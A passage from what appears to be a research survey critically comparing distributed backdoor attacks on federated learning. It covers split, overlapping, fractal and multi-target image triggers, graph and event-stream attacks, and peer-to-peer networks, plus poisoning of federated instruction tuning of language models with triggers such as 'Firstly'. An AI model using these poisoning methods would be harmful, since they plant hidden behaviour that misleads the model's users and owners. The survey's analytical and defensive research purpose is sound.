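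The effect of placement seems to depend on the data. In *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 14 attackers each train on a different combination of one, two or three of the four bars. Location made little difference to this attack, except when the trigger covered the digit in the centre of an MNIST image. In *ADCA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found only a small effect on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, which are all sets of colour photographs. They suggest that a trigger blends in almost anywhere on a richly textured image. MNIST digits are white on black, so a white bar stands out in an empty corner but can merge with the strokes of the digit in the centre.

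In *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (2023), an unsplit image trigger even worked best in the centre, where it also covered up the features the model would normally use. That paper studies a different form of federated learning, in which participants hold different features of the same examples. Xie and colleagues moved only a split trigger, so their tests can't show whether splitting makes a backdoor more sensitive to location.

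They also varied the gap between the bars. With no gap, DBA still succeeded on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but the backdoor faded faster, so they recommend leaving some space. On MNIST, the attack success rate dropped at medium gaps, when the lower right bar crossed the centre of the image. Liu and colleagues found a similar but smaller drop.

### Pieces in the corners

When the gap was widest, with one bar in each corner of the image, DBA had a low ASR on all three image datasets, both immediately and after honest training. Xie and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks, which examine small neighbourhoods of an image, might fail to recognise a trigger whose parts are so far apart.

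Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in federated self-supervised learning, where clients train a model on unlabeled images. In their setup, the attackers also combine their models with one another before each round. Placing four trigger pieces in the corners sharply reduced the ASR on all three datasets. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation with more confidence, but they did not test it separately.

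Lian and colleagues found the opposite on several datasets. The table shows how many percentage points the split trigger gained or lost relative to the full trigger. Both used the same four attackers and the same layout. In each cell, the first figure is from the end of the attack and the second is from 100 honest rounds later.

| Dataset and network | Bars close together | Bars in the corners |
|---|---|---|
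| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.6 → −9.6 | +7.1 → +16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −5.7 → −16.5 | +5.8 → +10.0 |
| Grayscale CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −1.2 → −7.0 | +6.8 → +18.5 |
| GTSRB traffic signs, ResNet-18 | −1.2 → −1.3 | +1.5 → +2.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | +0.1 → +0.1 | +0.2 → +0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | −53.8 → −54.0 | −62.9 → −48.4 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | −56.1 → −38.3 | −63.0 → −35.1 |

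In the first four rows, the corner split beat the full trigger in all five repetitions. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it also held up better than the full trigger after a later attempt to repair the model. The results on Fashion-MNIST with ResNet-18 don't show which layout is better because every attack success rate was above 99%. The corner split failed badly on the small convolutional networks, but Lian and colleagues did not retest it with the longer training that had removed the disadvantage of placing bars close together.

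On ResNet-18, the gain from moving the bars to the corners depended almost entirely on splitting the trigger. After the honest rounds, the move raised the split trigger's ASR by 28.5 points but the full trigger's by only 2.3. The small change for the full trigger also counts against the explanation based on distance, because the full trigger should have done worse if ResNet-18 couldn't connect bars in opposite corners.

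The explanation also assumes that the model has to recognise the four bars as one pattern. A model with several partly working triggers can recognise each bar where it is and combine the evidence in later layers, so the distance between them would matter much less. This would explain why the corner layout can work, but not why it works better than the compact one.

### Why the results conflict

The results conflict even on the same comparison. On CIFAR-10, moving the pieces to the corners lowered the split trigger's ASR in Xie and colleagues' tests but raised it in Lian and colleagues'. Both groups used a version of ResNet-18 and had attackers make six passes over their data, so too few passes are unlikely to explain the conflict on this dataset.

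A more promising difference is how the attackers sent their updates. In the DBA test, each attacker sent one scaled update, while Lian and colleagues' attackers sent about 20 unscaled updates each on average. If training on the last piece weakens the earlier ones, attackers who participate repeatedly can restore them, but the first three DBA attackers could not send another update. Bars close together might weaken less because the model treats them as similar, so training on one also strengthens those nearby. This is conjecture, since neither study tested whether training on one piece helps preserve the others.

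The results of Liu and colleagues are compatible with this explanation. They also used one scaled update per attacker, but the gap between bars had little effect on MNIST or CIFAR-10 over the range they tested. Each bar appeared in the training data of seven of their 14 attackers, so later attackers kept reinforcing what the model had learned about it. However, ten of the 14 also trained on at least two bars together, which would help the model if the difficulty were connecting distant pieces.

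This account explains Wang and colleagues' results less well. Their server selected ten of 25 clients per round for 25 rounds, so each attacker took part about ten times on average, and the corner layout still failed. Self-supervised training may be the reason. Their main method, SimCLR, teaches a model to recognise altered versions of the same image. These usually include random crops, which can easily cut off a trigger piece in the corner. Wang and colleagues did not test this either.

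Lian and colleagues repeated DBA's scaled schedule only with the bars close together. Running it with the bars in the corners, once with pieces and once with the full trigger, would show whether the schedule causes the conflict. It would not show why the corners helped in their own experiments, because moving the bars there changes both the distance between them and their position near the edge of the image. With the bars eight pixels apart on CIFAR-10, the split trigger led by 3.8 points after the honest rounds, compared with 16.6 in the corners. Greater distance may therefore help, but Lian and colleagues leave open whether distance or position is responsible.

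## Overlapping, adaptive and generated pieces

In DBA, each piece of the trigger depends on a single client, so a piece never enters training if the server never selects its client. With four attackers among 100 clients and ten selected per round, a 20-round attack has a 41% chance of missing at least one piece. A piece is also lost if its client drops out of the attack. Several later attacks therefore give each piece to more than one client.

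### Every combination of pieces

In Liu and colleagues' full combination backdoor attack (FCBA), each attacker trains on a different combination of the four bars. There are 2^4 = 16 combinations, including a clean image with no bars and the full set of four, which the attackers save for the test. The other 14 (four single bars, six pairs and four sets of three) each go to a different client. A bar is missed only if the server selects none of the seven clients that have it. The drawback is that it needs more attackers, and the number roughly doubles with each extra piece, reaching 30 for five pieces.

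The experiments used scaled updates, one per attacker. On CIFAR-10, the 14 attackers took their turns between rounds 314 and 340. Four DBA attackers finished in the same round, and only honest clients trained afterwards. These are the attack success rates 120 rounds later, in percent:

| Dataset | FCBA, 14 attackers | DBA, 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5 | 64.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
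| GTSRB | 57.8 | 1.0 |

Liu and colleagues matched the number of trigger pixels between FCBA and DBA, as the DBA paper had done in its own comparison. On MNIST, each FCBA attacker poisoned 3 images per batch with an average of two bars each, for a total of 3 × 2 × 14 = 84 bars. To match this, each DBA attacker poisoned 21 images with one bar each (21 × 1 × 4 = 84). FCBA therefore used half as many poisoned images as DBA, but it submitted 14 scaled updates to DBA's four.

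The matching may also have put DBA at a disadvantage. On CIFAR-10, it meant that DBA had to poison 14 images per batch, whereas Xie and colleagues had used 5 and found that too high a poison ratio weakens the attack.

An appendix partly addresses the difference in updates. Liu and colleagues also gave DBA 14 injections, keeping the total number of poisoned pixels the same. In one version, the four original clients shared the injections, and in the other, 14 clients made one each. The researchers concluded that the extra rounds made the backdoor last longer and that the combinations helped too, but they were uncertain about the effect of using more clients. None of these controls used the full trigger, so they can show that combinations beat single bars but not that either beats an undivided trigger.

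Liu and colleagues think that combinations help because they teach the model how the bars relate to one another, and because an image with three bars resembles the full trigger more than an image with one. Their evidence is a set of t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Clean and triggered images of the digit 3 were further apart in the plots for FCBA than in those for DBA. But t-SNE doesn't preserve distances faithfully, so the plots only weakly support this explanation.

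FCBA also did badly when clients' data differed a lot. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, some clients had fewer than 100 images and others more than 1,000, and both the backdoor's success rate and clean accuracy fell significantly. An attacker with very few images may be unable to teach the model its combination of trigger pieces.

The main practical obstacle is the number of attackers, since 14 of 100 clients is a far larger share than DBA's four.

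### Shares that overlap

SSRDBA, which Yang and colleagues published in 2025, produces overlapping pieces with fewer clients. It uses an idea from secret sharing, which divides a secret so that any group of a certain size can reconstruct it. Lian and colleagues describe the arrangement as a cycle. With four pieces and two per client, client 1 has pieces 1 and 2, client 2 has 2 and 3, client 3 has 3 and 4, and client 4 has 4 and 1.

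Any three of these clients cover the whole trigger, because each piece has two holders and only one client is absent. Clients 1 and 3 also have all four pieces between them, as do clients 2 and 4. The other four pairs each lack one piece. Clients 1 and 2, for example, lack piece 4. In general, with n pieces and m per client, any n − m + 1 clients are enough, because at most m − 1 are absent and every piece has m holders.

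In the 20-round example, overlapping shares reduce the chance of missing a piece from 41% to about 5%. This advantage disappears in long attacks. Over 200 rounds, the server will almost certainly select every attacker at least once, so all the pieces enter training even if they don't overlap.

The comparison with secret sharing is loose. In a proper secret-sharing scheme, a group that is too small learns nothing about the secret, but here two neighbouring clients together contribute three quarters of the trigger.

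Lian and colleagues report that the SSRDBA experiments used the same total trigger size as DBA but fewer attackers, 7 rather than 12 on Fashion-MNIST and 9 rather than 16 on CIFAR-10. These two set-ups had 30 and 40 clients, and every client joined every round, so a piece of the trigger could go missing only if an attacker refused to cooperate. They tested that case directly, but did not track the backdoor through a period of purely honest training.

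SATA, by Ai and Cao (2025), overlaps the pieces during local training. Each attacker has its own piece but sometimes associates other pieces with it, with a probability of 0.5 in the main experiment. The attackers also gradually strengthen the attack over the first 20 rounds. Lian and colleagues report that SATA retained an attack success rate of 86.7% on CIFAR-10 after 200 attack rounds and 100 honest rounds.

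That figure is the best of three runs, so it can't be compared directly with averages from other papers. SATA also had five attackers among 50 clients, with ten clients selected per round. Those attackers would have submitted about 200 malicious updates during the attack, compared with about 80 for four attackers among 100 clients.

### Controlled tests of overlap

Lian and colleagues tested the cyclic arrangement by adding a fourth arm, D, to their paired experiment. Its four attackers submit as many updates and poison as many images as those in B and C, but each stamps two neighbouring pieces. The table shows the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after 100 honest rounds, in percent:

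| Network and participation | B: full trigger | C: one piece | D: two pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random | 53.2 | 43.6 | 56.6 |
| ResNet-18, forced | 32.0 | 26.0 | 36.1 |
| VGG-11, random | 60.8 | 44.3 | 58.8 |
| VGG-11, forced | 35.1 | 27.3 | 38.8 |

Overlapping pieces kept 10 to 14 points more than disjoint ones, though the gain varied between repetitions, from 1.3 to 24.5 points on VGG-11 with random participation. The overlapping pieces did about as well as the full trigger with half as many trigger pixels.

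Images with two pieces carry twice as many trigger pixels and look more like the full trigger that the attacker later uses, which is a likelier reason than better coverage for why D kept more than C. Under forced participation, every piece enters every round in both C and D, yet D still kept more, so better coverage can't be the main reason.

Lian and colleagues also compared D with a version of B whose attackers put the full trigger on half as many images, so that both used the same number of trigger pixels. On ResNet-18 with random participation, D led by 3.4 points at the end of the attack and by 6.8 after the honest rounds, and it was ahead in every repetition. With a fixed number of pixels, putting half the trigger on more images worked better than putting the whole trigger on fewer. But an attacker that can put the full trigger on just as many images gains little from overlap.

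Overlap made a larger difference on the small convolutional networks, where attackers with one piece had often failed after only two passes over their data. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack success rate at the end of the attack was 94.3% with two pieces per client and 40.6% with one. Attackers with more pieces therefore seem to need less training.

Models trained on overlapping shares also depended more on the whole trigger than models trained on disjoint pieces did. Their best single piece typically had 62% of the full trigger's success rate, which is lower than with disjoint pieces but much higher than in models trained on the full trigger.

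The test of FCBA's combinations used 14 attackers with random participation. In one arm each attacker had a different combination, and in another all 14 had the full trigger. The table gives the average differences in percentage points, first at the end of the attack and then after 100 honest rounds:

| Dataset and network | 14 attackers instead of one, full trigger | Combinations instead of full trigger, 14 attackers |
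|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +48.7 → +58.2 | +1.0 → +9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | +74.5 → +83.4 | +0.2 → +1.9 |

The combinations were ahead in all five repetitions on both datasets, so they probably help. Their gain on CIFAR-10 after the honest rounds ranged from 2.9 to 16.3 points, much smaller than the gain from having 14 attackers. Matching the number of trigger pixels hardly changed the result on CIFAR-10, where the combinations then led by 2.5 and 8.8 points.

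Splitting did better here than with DBA's pieces, where four attackers ended up behind the full trigger on the same network. Lian and colleagues did not test 14 attackers with one piece each, so the difference may come from the combinations or from the larger number of attackers. They also used unscaled updates over 200 rounds, not the scaled attack that produced FCBA's published figures.

### Pieces that adapt to the model

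The attacks above all cut up a fixed pattern. In *ADCA*, Wang and colleagues point out that nobody has systematically investigated how best to divide a trigger. Attackers can instead compute the pieces. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* describes an early example by Gong and colleagues, in which the attackers behave honestly until the global model is close to convergence. Each attacker then uses the model to optimise the pixels of its own patch, so that the patch pushes images towards the target class even before any poisoning. It then poisons its data with the patch. At test time, all the patches are put on one image.

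SADBA, by Feng and colleagues (2025), adapts both the pieces and the local models, and submits scaled updates on a single-shot schedule. Its objective accounts for two backdoor-detection methods, but Lian and colleagues found no comprehensive test against defences. Feng and colleagues track the backdoor for 50 rounds after the injection and study what percentage of clients an attacker needs to control, but that percentage doesn't show how many malicious updates reached the server.

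DynamicTriggers (2024) uses a filter that responds to edges to generate a different pattern for each image, then divides the pattern into four parts. Lian and colleagues could not determine how many clients took part in its tests, so its results are hard to compare with those of other papers.

### Fractal pieces

In DBA, each client's pattern is weaker than the full trigger, so attackers may need to poison more images. Wang, Shen and Lam (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Threats*, try to avoid this with fractals, shapes whose parts resemble the whole. They use the Koch curve, which is drawn by replacing the middle third of a line with two sides of a triangle and repeating this on every new segment. The curve consists of four copies of itself, each a third of the size, so a client with one part still has a small version of the complete shape.

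An exactly repeating shape would leave regular traces that a defender could look for. The attackers therefore rotate the segments by random angles, which are large early in the attack and small towards the end. Removing these rotations raised the attack success rate from 92.3% to 95.1%, but it also raised the detection rate from 12.3% to 41.2%.

On CIFAR-10, with ten malicious clients among 100, the fractal attack reached a 92.3% success rate with 1,120 poisoned images. DBA reached 78.5% with 1,795, so the fractal attack used 62.4% as many. Elsewhere, however, the paper gives 1,250 images for the fractal attack at the same success rate.

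A more serious problem is that its mathematical explanation is inconsistent. One theorem makes the strength of a fractal piece proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of pieces. With 16 pieces, that is about 6% of the full trigger's strength, less than the 11% that the paper gives as the limit for an ordinary DBA piece, so this formula would predict that fractal pieces are weaker. A later theorem derives the saving in poisoned images from a different formula, in which the strength falls more slowly as n increases.

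The experiments are better evidence that the shape matters. Wang and colleagues varied the fractal dimension, a measure of how jagged the curve is. The attack success rate was 76.4% at a dimension of 1.0 and 92.3% at 1.26, the value for the Koch curve. But a more jagged curve is also longer and probably covers more pixels, so the gain may come from a larger trigger rather than from parts that resemble the whole. Giving the same ten attackers the complete curve would have shown whether dividing it helped.

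### Choosing clients by how their models respond

In *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study which networks are most receptive to fractal patterns. They divide the strength of a network's response to a fractal pattern by that of its response to an ordinary fixed trigger. A ratio above 1 means the network responds more strongly to the fractal. The attacker estimates the ratio for each client, multiplies it by the client's weight in the server's average, and attacks through the clients with the highest scores.

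The attack worked better on ResNet and DenseNet, whose extra connections carry signals past intermediate layers, than on VGG or a vision transformer. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 76.0% with the transformer. Results from one network may therefore not generalise to others. The extra connections may not explain the difference, because the four architectures differ in many other ways.

The method for choosing clients is less convincing. The server can average clients' weights only if they all train the same architecture, so architecture can't distinguish clients within a federation. Wang and colleagues say that clients can still respond differently because their data and training differ. But they estimate those responses with a small test dataset that the server sends to the clients, and they let the attacker choose from all the clients. An attacker would not normally have the server's help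 or a free choice of clients.

The malicious clients all use the same fractal pattern, at strengths that depend on the client. Despite the paper's title, this does not establish that the trigger is split, so the results provide little evidence about dividing a trigger.

Members of the same team followed this with FDBA (2026), which combines more finely divided triggers with aligned updates. Lian and colleagues report that 10% of clients were malicious in its tests and that the poison ratio varied from 1% to 10%. The experiments on FDBA and the fractal and structure-aware attacks did not measure success after the malicious updates stopped, so they provide no evidence about persistence.

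### Several target classes

An attacker may want to cause more than one kind of mistake, for example by using one trigger to make a model read a traffic sign as a speed limit and another to make it read the sign as a right of way. In *Act in Collusion*, Liu, Man and colleagues (2024) give each malicious client its own trigger and target class, which they call a distributed multi-target backdoor attack (DMBA). The clients no longer contribute to a common trigger, and each one's training can undo the effect of another's.

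They first used an adapted version of DBA to show the problem. Three clients attacked a traffic-sign model, each using a white block in a different corner and aiming for a different target. When the model learned a new backdoor, an earlier one often failed.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to updates that pull in opposite directions when the server averages them. They measured the cosine similarity between the clients' gradients in the final layer, where 1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite. But the three values were −0.11, −0.17 and −0.04, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular. Some opposition is expected in this layer anyway, because raising the score of one target class lowers the probability of the others.

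The attackers also submitted their updates in different rounds, so those updates were not averaged together. A simpler explanation is that each attacker trained without the others' triggers and scaled up its update, so the model lost the earlier backdoors.

DMBA's main remedy, backdoor replay, works under either explanation. Each attacker adds a few poisoned images from the other attackers to its own batches. For example, a batch of 64 could contain 10 images with the attacker's own trigger, 3 from each of two other attackers, and 48 clean images. Like SATA and the overlapping shares, replay has each client train on some of what the others are training on.

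Replay requires a single client to learn several triggers with different labels, and the model may confuse triggers that look alike. DMBA therefore puts each trigger in a different colour channel (red, green or blue) and alters a different block of frequencies within it. A fourth attacker's trigger would have to share a channel with another trigger, and only their frequencies would distinguish them.

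With both measures, all the backdoors had success rates above 80% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. Some fell below 50% with the comparison methods, and a few came close to zero.

In MT-FBA, the attack in *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation*, every malicious client works on triggers for all the classes. Lian and colleagues, however, group it with DMBA as an attack that assigns different triggers and targets to different clients. Each trigger is as large as the image and very faint, changing a CIFAR-10 pixel by at most 16 on a scale of 255.

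The attackers wait until the global model has nearly converged. For each class, they then optimise a pattern that makes the model more confident about images of that class. They average their patterns class by class, much as the server averages models, and repeat this for 40 rounds. They then add the merged patterns to their training images and keep the correct labels. To make the model predict "bird", an attacker adds the bird pattern to a picture of something else.

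This design should cause less interference than DMBA's, because all the attackers train on the same set of triggers and no poisoned image has a false label. The success rate still varied between target classes on CIFAR-10, where the best trigger reached nearly 95%.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from a backdoor. The attackers optimise the patterns on a model before poisoning it, so the patterns should already fool it to some extent, as adversarial examples do. In a separate test that the paper calls zero-shot, transferred triggers succeeded 77.39% of the time. The backdoor accounts only for the success that poisoning adds, and measuring this requires testing the same trigger on a clean model too.

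## Split triggers in graphs, event streams, text and serverless networks

Apart from the loan records in the DBA paper, the split triggers so far have all been image patterns. An attacker can also split a trigger in other kinds of data, but the pieces then take a different form and may combine in a different place.

### Graphs

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, as a molecule consists of atoms joined by bonds. In the attacks described here, clients train a shared network to classify whole graphs. The trigger is a small subgraph. An attacker picks a few nodes of a training graph, connects them in a chosen pattern and changes the graph's label to the target class. In a distributed attack, each malicious client uses its own smaller subgraph, and the attacker later puts all these subgraphs into one test graph.

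*More is Better (Mostly)* compared this attack with one in which a single client trains on the full trigger. The distributed attack had a higher success rate in almost every case. But it also used two or three attackers instead of one, and the federation had only five clients, according to Lian and colleagues, so the extra attackers alone could explain the gain.

More surprisingly, single pieces could work as well as the whole trigger even when one client had trained on all of it, unlike in image models. This may be because a graph network has no fixed positions. It combines each node's features with those of its neighbours and then summarises all the nodes, so part of a random subgraph may produce much the same signal as the whole. If so, splitting the trigger changes little about what the model learns from each client, and a defender who removes one subgraph from a test graph can't assume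 that the rest is harmless.

### A learned graph trigger and a certificate

*Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces randomly placed, random subgraph triggers with a generator that learns where to put the trigger in each graph and what shape to give it. The trigger can therefore differ from one graph to the next, whereas DBA's attackers all use pieces of one fixed pattern. The attack, Opt-GDBA, had a success rate above 90% on almost all of six datasets. According to Lian and colleagues, 20% of clients were malicious and the server selected half of the clients per round.

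The gain over random subgraphs shows the value of a better trigger, but not whether the attackers benefit from having separate pieces. Testing that would require giving the same clients one shared learned trigger.

Yang and colleagues also developed a defence that works on a trained model, even one that contains a backdoor. It divides each test graph into many subgraphs, has the model classify each one separately, and takes a majority vote. The division limits how many subgraphs a trigger of a given size can affect. If that limit is k, the trigger can move at most k votes from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by at most 2k. The trigger therefore cannot change the result if the winning class leads by more than 2k votes.

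Suppose 40 of 50 subgraphs vote for one class and 10 vote for another. A trigger that changes 14 votes leaves the first class ahead by 26 to 24, and one that changes 15 produces a tie. The guarantee does not depend on the trigger's shape or location. Yang and colleagues prove that it is tight, meaning that no stronger guarantee is possible without further assumptions about the model.

Yang and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of clean test graphs that the vote classifies correctly and whose classification no trigger up to a given size could change. For triggers of size 20, it was close to the model's normal accuracy in some cases and moderately lower in others. On test graphs that carried Opt-GDBA's own triggers, the certified backdoor accuracy was always 0, which they take to mean that the defence fully stops the attack.

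Splitting the trigger gives an attacker no advantage against this kind of guarantee. The certificate depends on how much of the test graph the attacker changes, and the full trigger is the same size however many clients helped to plant it.

### Event streams

An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel as they happen, so its output is a stream of events. Spiking neural networks suit such data because their neurons also process events. Each neuron builds up charge from incoming spikes and sends out a spike when the charge reaches a threshold.

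In *Time-Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Spiking Learning*, Abad, Picek and Urbieta (2024) split a trigger across time in an attack they call Time Bandits. They grouped each recording into 16 frames and used a patch in the top left corner as the trigger. With two attackers, one stamps the patch on the first eight frames of its training recordings and the other stamps it on the last eight. With eight attackers, each stamps two frames. At test time, the patch appears in all 16 frames.

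They tested it on event-camera versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on Gesture, a set of recordings of people making 11 hand gestures. The table gives attack success rates in percent with 25 clients. The single attacker stamps every frame and scales its update.

| Data and share of clients selected per round | One attacker, all frames | Two attackers | Four attackers | Eight attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
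| MNIST, all | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST, 10% | 39.4 | 4.6 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, all | 97.8 | 86.6 | 100 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 14.0 | 11.5 | 56.6 | 54.7 |
| Gesture, all | 24.8 | 26.0 | 59.7 | 76.0 |
| Gesture, 10% | 11.2 | 8.0 | 25.2 | 42.2 |

Abad and colleagues compared two attackers, each with a time slice of the trigger, against a single scaled attacker in 27 combinations of dataset, number of clients and share selected. The two attackers did better in 13, worse in 8 and tied at 100% in 6, which is more mixed than the paper's conclusion that two generally do better than one. The clear improvements came with four or eight attackers. Each of those had a shorter slice of the trigger, so the improvements probably came from the number of attackers rather than the slicing. The paper did not test several attackers who all stamped every frame.

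The two attackers' 4.6% on MNIST is unusual, since they reached 100% in all eight other MNIST settings with evenly distributed data. Abad and colleagues attribute such failures to the server selecting the attackers only in early rounds, after which honest training erases the backdoor. That is plausible here, since about four rounds in five would include neither attacker.

Abad and colleagues again cite the attackers' absence from later rounds to explain another result, but the explanation works less well here. With 50 clients, half of them selected per round, eight attackers reached only 50.2% on MNIST, yet all eight would be absent from only about one round in 500. Some slices may have faded while others survived, or a few of the four runs behind the average may have failed for another reason. Testing the slices separately would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

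Abad and colleagues also found that poisoned recordings look more like clean ones when each attacker changes fewer frames. On MNIST, the average squared difference between poisoned and clean recordings fell from 8.57 with one attacker to 2.14 with two. This could help attackers evade someone who inspects the training data on a client's device. However, the server never sees those data, and the test recording still carries the patch in every frame.

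*Spikewhisper* (2024), which a different group developed at the same time, also assigns different frames to different clients. They use different local triggers too, so the pieces differ in both timing and pattern.

### Text

In federated instruction tuning, clients fine-tune a shared language model on their own question-and-answer examples. To save computing power, they usually train only small added sets of weights, called adapters, which the server then averages.

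*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies a case with no malicious clients. An attacker publishes poisoned examples online, and honest clients unknowingly include them in their training data. The trigger is either an ordinary word, "Firstly", or inserted nonsense tokens such as "cf" and "tq". The attack spreads poisoned data across clients but does not split the trigger among them.

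They fine-tuned Vicuna and Llama 2, each with seven billion weights, across ten clients for 100 rounds. When 10% of the training data was poisoned and the poisoned examples were spread over all the clients, the attack success rate was between 92.8% and 99.5%. Poisoning 2% of the data gave a success rate above 70%, and the rate levelled off near 95% once about 6% was poisoned. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly.

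Zhao and colleagues describe this as a weak signal that adds up. The main-task parts of the clients' updates vary, but the poisoned examples push every affected client's update in a similar direction, v. To measure the effect, they estimate v as the difference between the average update of affected clients and that of clean clients, scaled to length 1. They then calculate the backdoor signal-to-noise ratio:

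BSNR = ‖part of the global update along v‖² / ‖rest of the global update‖²

The ratio rose quickly early in training, peaked and then declined. This fits Zhao and colleagues' account that once a model has learned the backdoor, it makes few errors on poisoned examples, so those examples no longer change its weights much. The peak was highest when about half of the clients were affected. They attribute the lower peaks above that share to the measurement, because having fewer clean clients gives a poorer estimate of v.

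The theory is only approximate. If the signals add, the part of the average update along v grows in proportion to the share of affected clients, and its square grows quadratically. Four times as many affected clients should then produce roughly 16 times the ratio, but Zhao and colleagues predict and report a nearly linear increase. Calculating the ratio also requires knowing which clients have poisoned data, so a server couldn't use it directly to detect the attack.

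With the poison ratio fixed at 10%, raising the number of affected clients from one to four increased the attack success rate from below 1% to above 60%. The ratio appears to apply to each affected client's data, in which case the total amount of poison also rose fourfold. The increase in success would then reflect both the additional poison and its spread across more clients, as in DBA's comparison with a single attacker.

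In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Krum and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates, kept the attack success rate close to 0 as long as fewer than half of the clients were affected. Both defences failed once affected clients were in the majority, because poisoned updates were then the normal ones. A public dataset that most clients use could create such a majority. These results support a narrower claim than the abstract's statement that existing defences are fundamentally ineffective against this threat.

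Deliberately malicious clients can succeed in much smaller numbers. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) changes the internal vectors for rare words, which seldom appear in honest clients' text. On SST-2, a simple sentiment-analysis dataset, 0.1% of clients were enough for a success rate above 90%.

A text version of DBA would give each malicious client one word of a longer trigger and put all the words into the final prompt. Lian and colleagues identify four forms of split trigger in the literature (image regions, overlapping combinations, subgraphs and time slices), none of which divides text. In October 2026, *FedGraph* still described backdoors in federated fine-tuning as underexplored. It is therefore still an open question whether splitting the trigger helps in language models.

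### Networks without a server

In peer-to-peer federated learning, no server combines the updates. Each client, or peer, trains its own model, exchanges the model or its update with the peers it is connected to, and averages what it receives with its own. There is no single global model, so researchers average the attack success rate over all the peers' models.

Suppose the peers form a ring, and each averages its weights equally with those of its two neighbours. If an attacker adds 0.9 to one of its weights, the increase after one exchange is 0.3 for the attacker and each neighbour. After two exchanges, it is still 0.3 for the attacker, but 0.2 for its neighbours and 0.1 for the peers two steps away. The change weakens as it spreads, and honest training also counteracts it.

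This is a problem for a split trigger because a peer may be close to the attacker with the first piece and far from the one with the fourth. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *DBA-DFL* that DBA's success rate dropped significantly when the attackers were unevenly spread over the network. They designed an attack that adapts to the attackers' positions, since attackers usually can't choose them.

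The attackers first estimate how far apart they are. Each one trains its model to mislabel a signature image, for example a shark as a ship. The other attackers record how often their own models make the same mistake over the first 100 rounds. A separate neural network, trained by the attackers on a practice federation with known distances, converts these records into distance estimates. The attackers then form groups of near neighbours. Each group has all the pieces of the trigger, and its members swap pieces at random every round.

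Liu and colleagues tested this with ten attackers among 40 peers and two standard mixing methods. These are the attack success rates in percent:

| Mixing method | DBA | Full trigger | Grouped pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | 65.6 | 78.2 | 80.1 |
| DSGD | 71.2 | 76.4 | 83.1 |

The full trigger beat ordinary DBA with both methods, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this runs against the motivation for DBA. Their introduction describes the alternative to DBA as giving the full trigger to all the attackers, but they don't specify how many attackers used it in the experiment. If all ten did, this is close to the comparison missing from the DBA paper, and the split trigger did worse. Grouping made up the difference, though it led the full trigger by only 1.9 points with Swift. It also stayed ahead when the peers used either FLIP or FedGame as a defence.

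The attack's success rate depends on the number of groups. On a ring with Swift, it rose from 78.9% with two groups to 81.8% with four, then fell to 75.2% with five. With ten attackers, five groups average only two members each, so each attacker gets a larger piece of the trigger and the attack becomes more like one that uses the full trigger.

An attacker's position in the network also matters when the trigger is undivided, but perhaps only for a while. In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) placed three attackers with the full trigger in a network of 60 peers that learned to read handwritten digits. The attackers multiplied their updates by 10. At 90% to 93% clean accuracy, attackers at well-connected peers were generally about twice as successful as randomly placed ones. By 97%, the attack was highly successful wherever the attackers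 were.

Once the models had converged, an attacker that could see only 20% of the network and picked the best-connected peers there had a 98% success rate, compared with 99% for one that could see the whole network.

These results are compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding. In Syros and colleagues' networks, no two peers were more than five connections apart, and each attacker spread the complete backdoor. On a ring of 40 peers, the greatest distance is 20 connections, and each piece of a split trigger has to travel that distance separately. Neither study varied both the network and the split, so the relative importance of these two factors is unknown.

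Syros and colleagues found that networks with hubs (a few peers with very many connections) were the most vulnerable, and they attribute this to the hubs. However, their hub network had 576 connections, compared with 360 in a small-world network and 166 in a random one. Updates travel more easily through a denser network whether or not it has hubs, so the test should have compared networks with the same number of connections.

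The lack of a server makes some defences harder but allows a new one, because each peer knows that its own update is honest. Syros and colleagues therefore have peers clip their neighbours' updates to a length of 0.1 and their own to 1. With six attackers among 60 peers, this reduced the attack success rate to 0 after 200 rounds, while clean accuracy reached 96%. A single limit of 0.25 for all updates left the attack success rate at 40% and reduced accuracy much more. However, the two-limit approach makes a peer learn less from others, which matters most to peers with little data of their own.

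### Vertical federated learning

Clients in all the systems above hold different examples of the same kind, but in vertical federated learning they hold different features of the same examples. For instance, a bank and a shop might have the same customers, but the bank has records of their loans and the shop has records of their purchases. Each party runs its features through its own part of the model and sends the output to the party with the labels, which combines the outputs into a prediction.

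An attacker in vertical federated learning can change only its own features, and it usually can't see or alter the labels. In *BadVFL* (2023), the attacker first infers which records belong to which class, then plants a trigger in its own features without changing any labels. *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* presents a different attack, also called BadVFL. *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning* (2025) extends the threat to graph data, also without access to the labels.

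In BadVFL, one attacker supplies the whole trigger, so the trigger is not split. The attacker can place it only in part of each record, because the features are divided among the parties.

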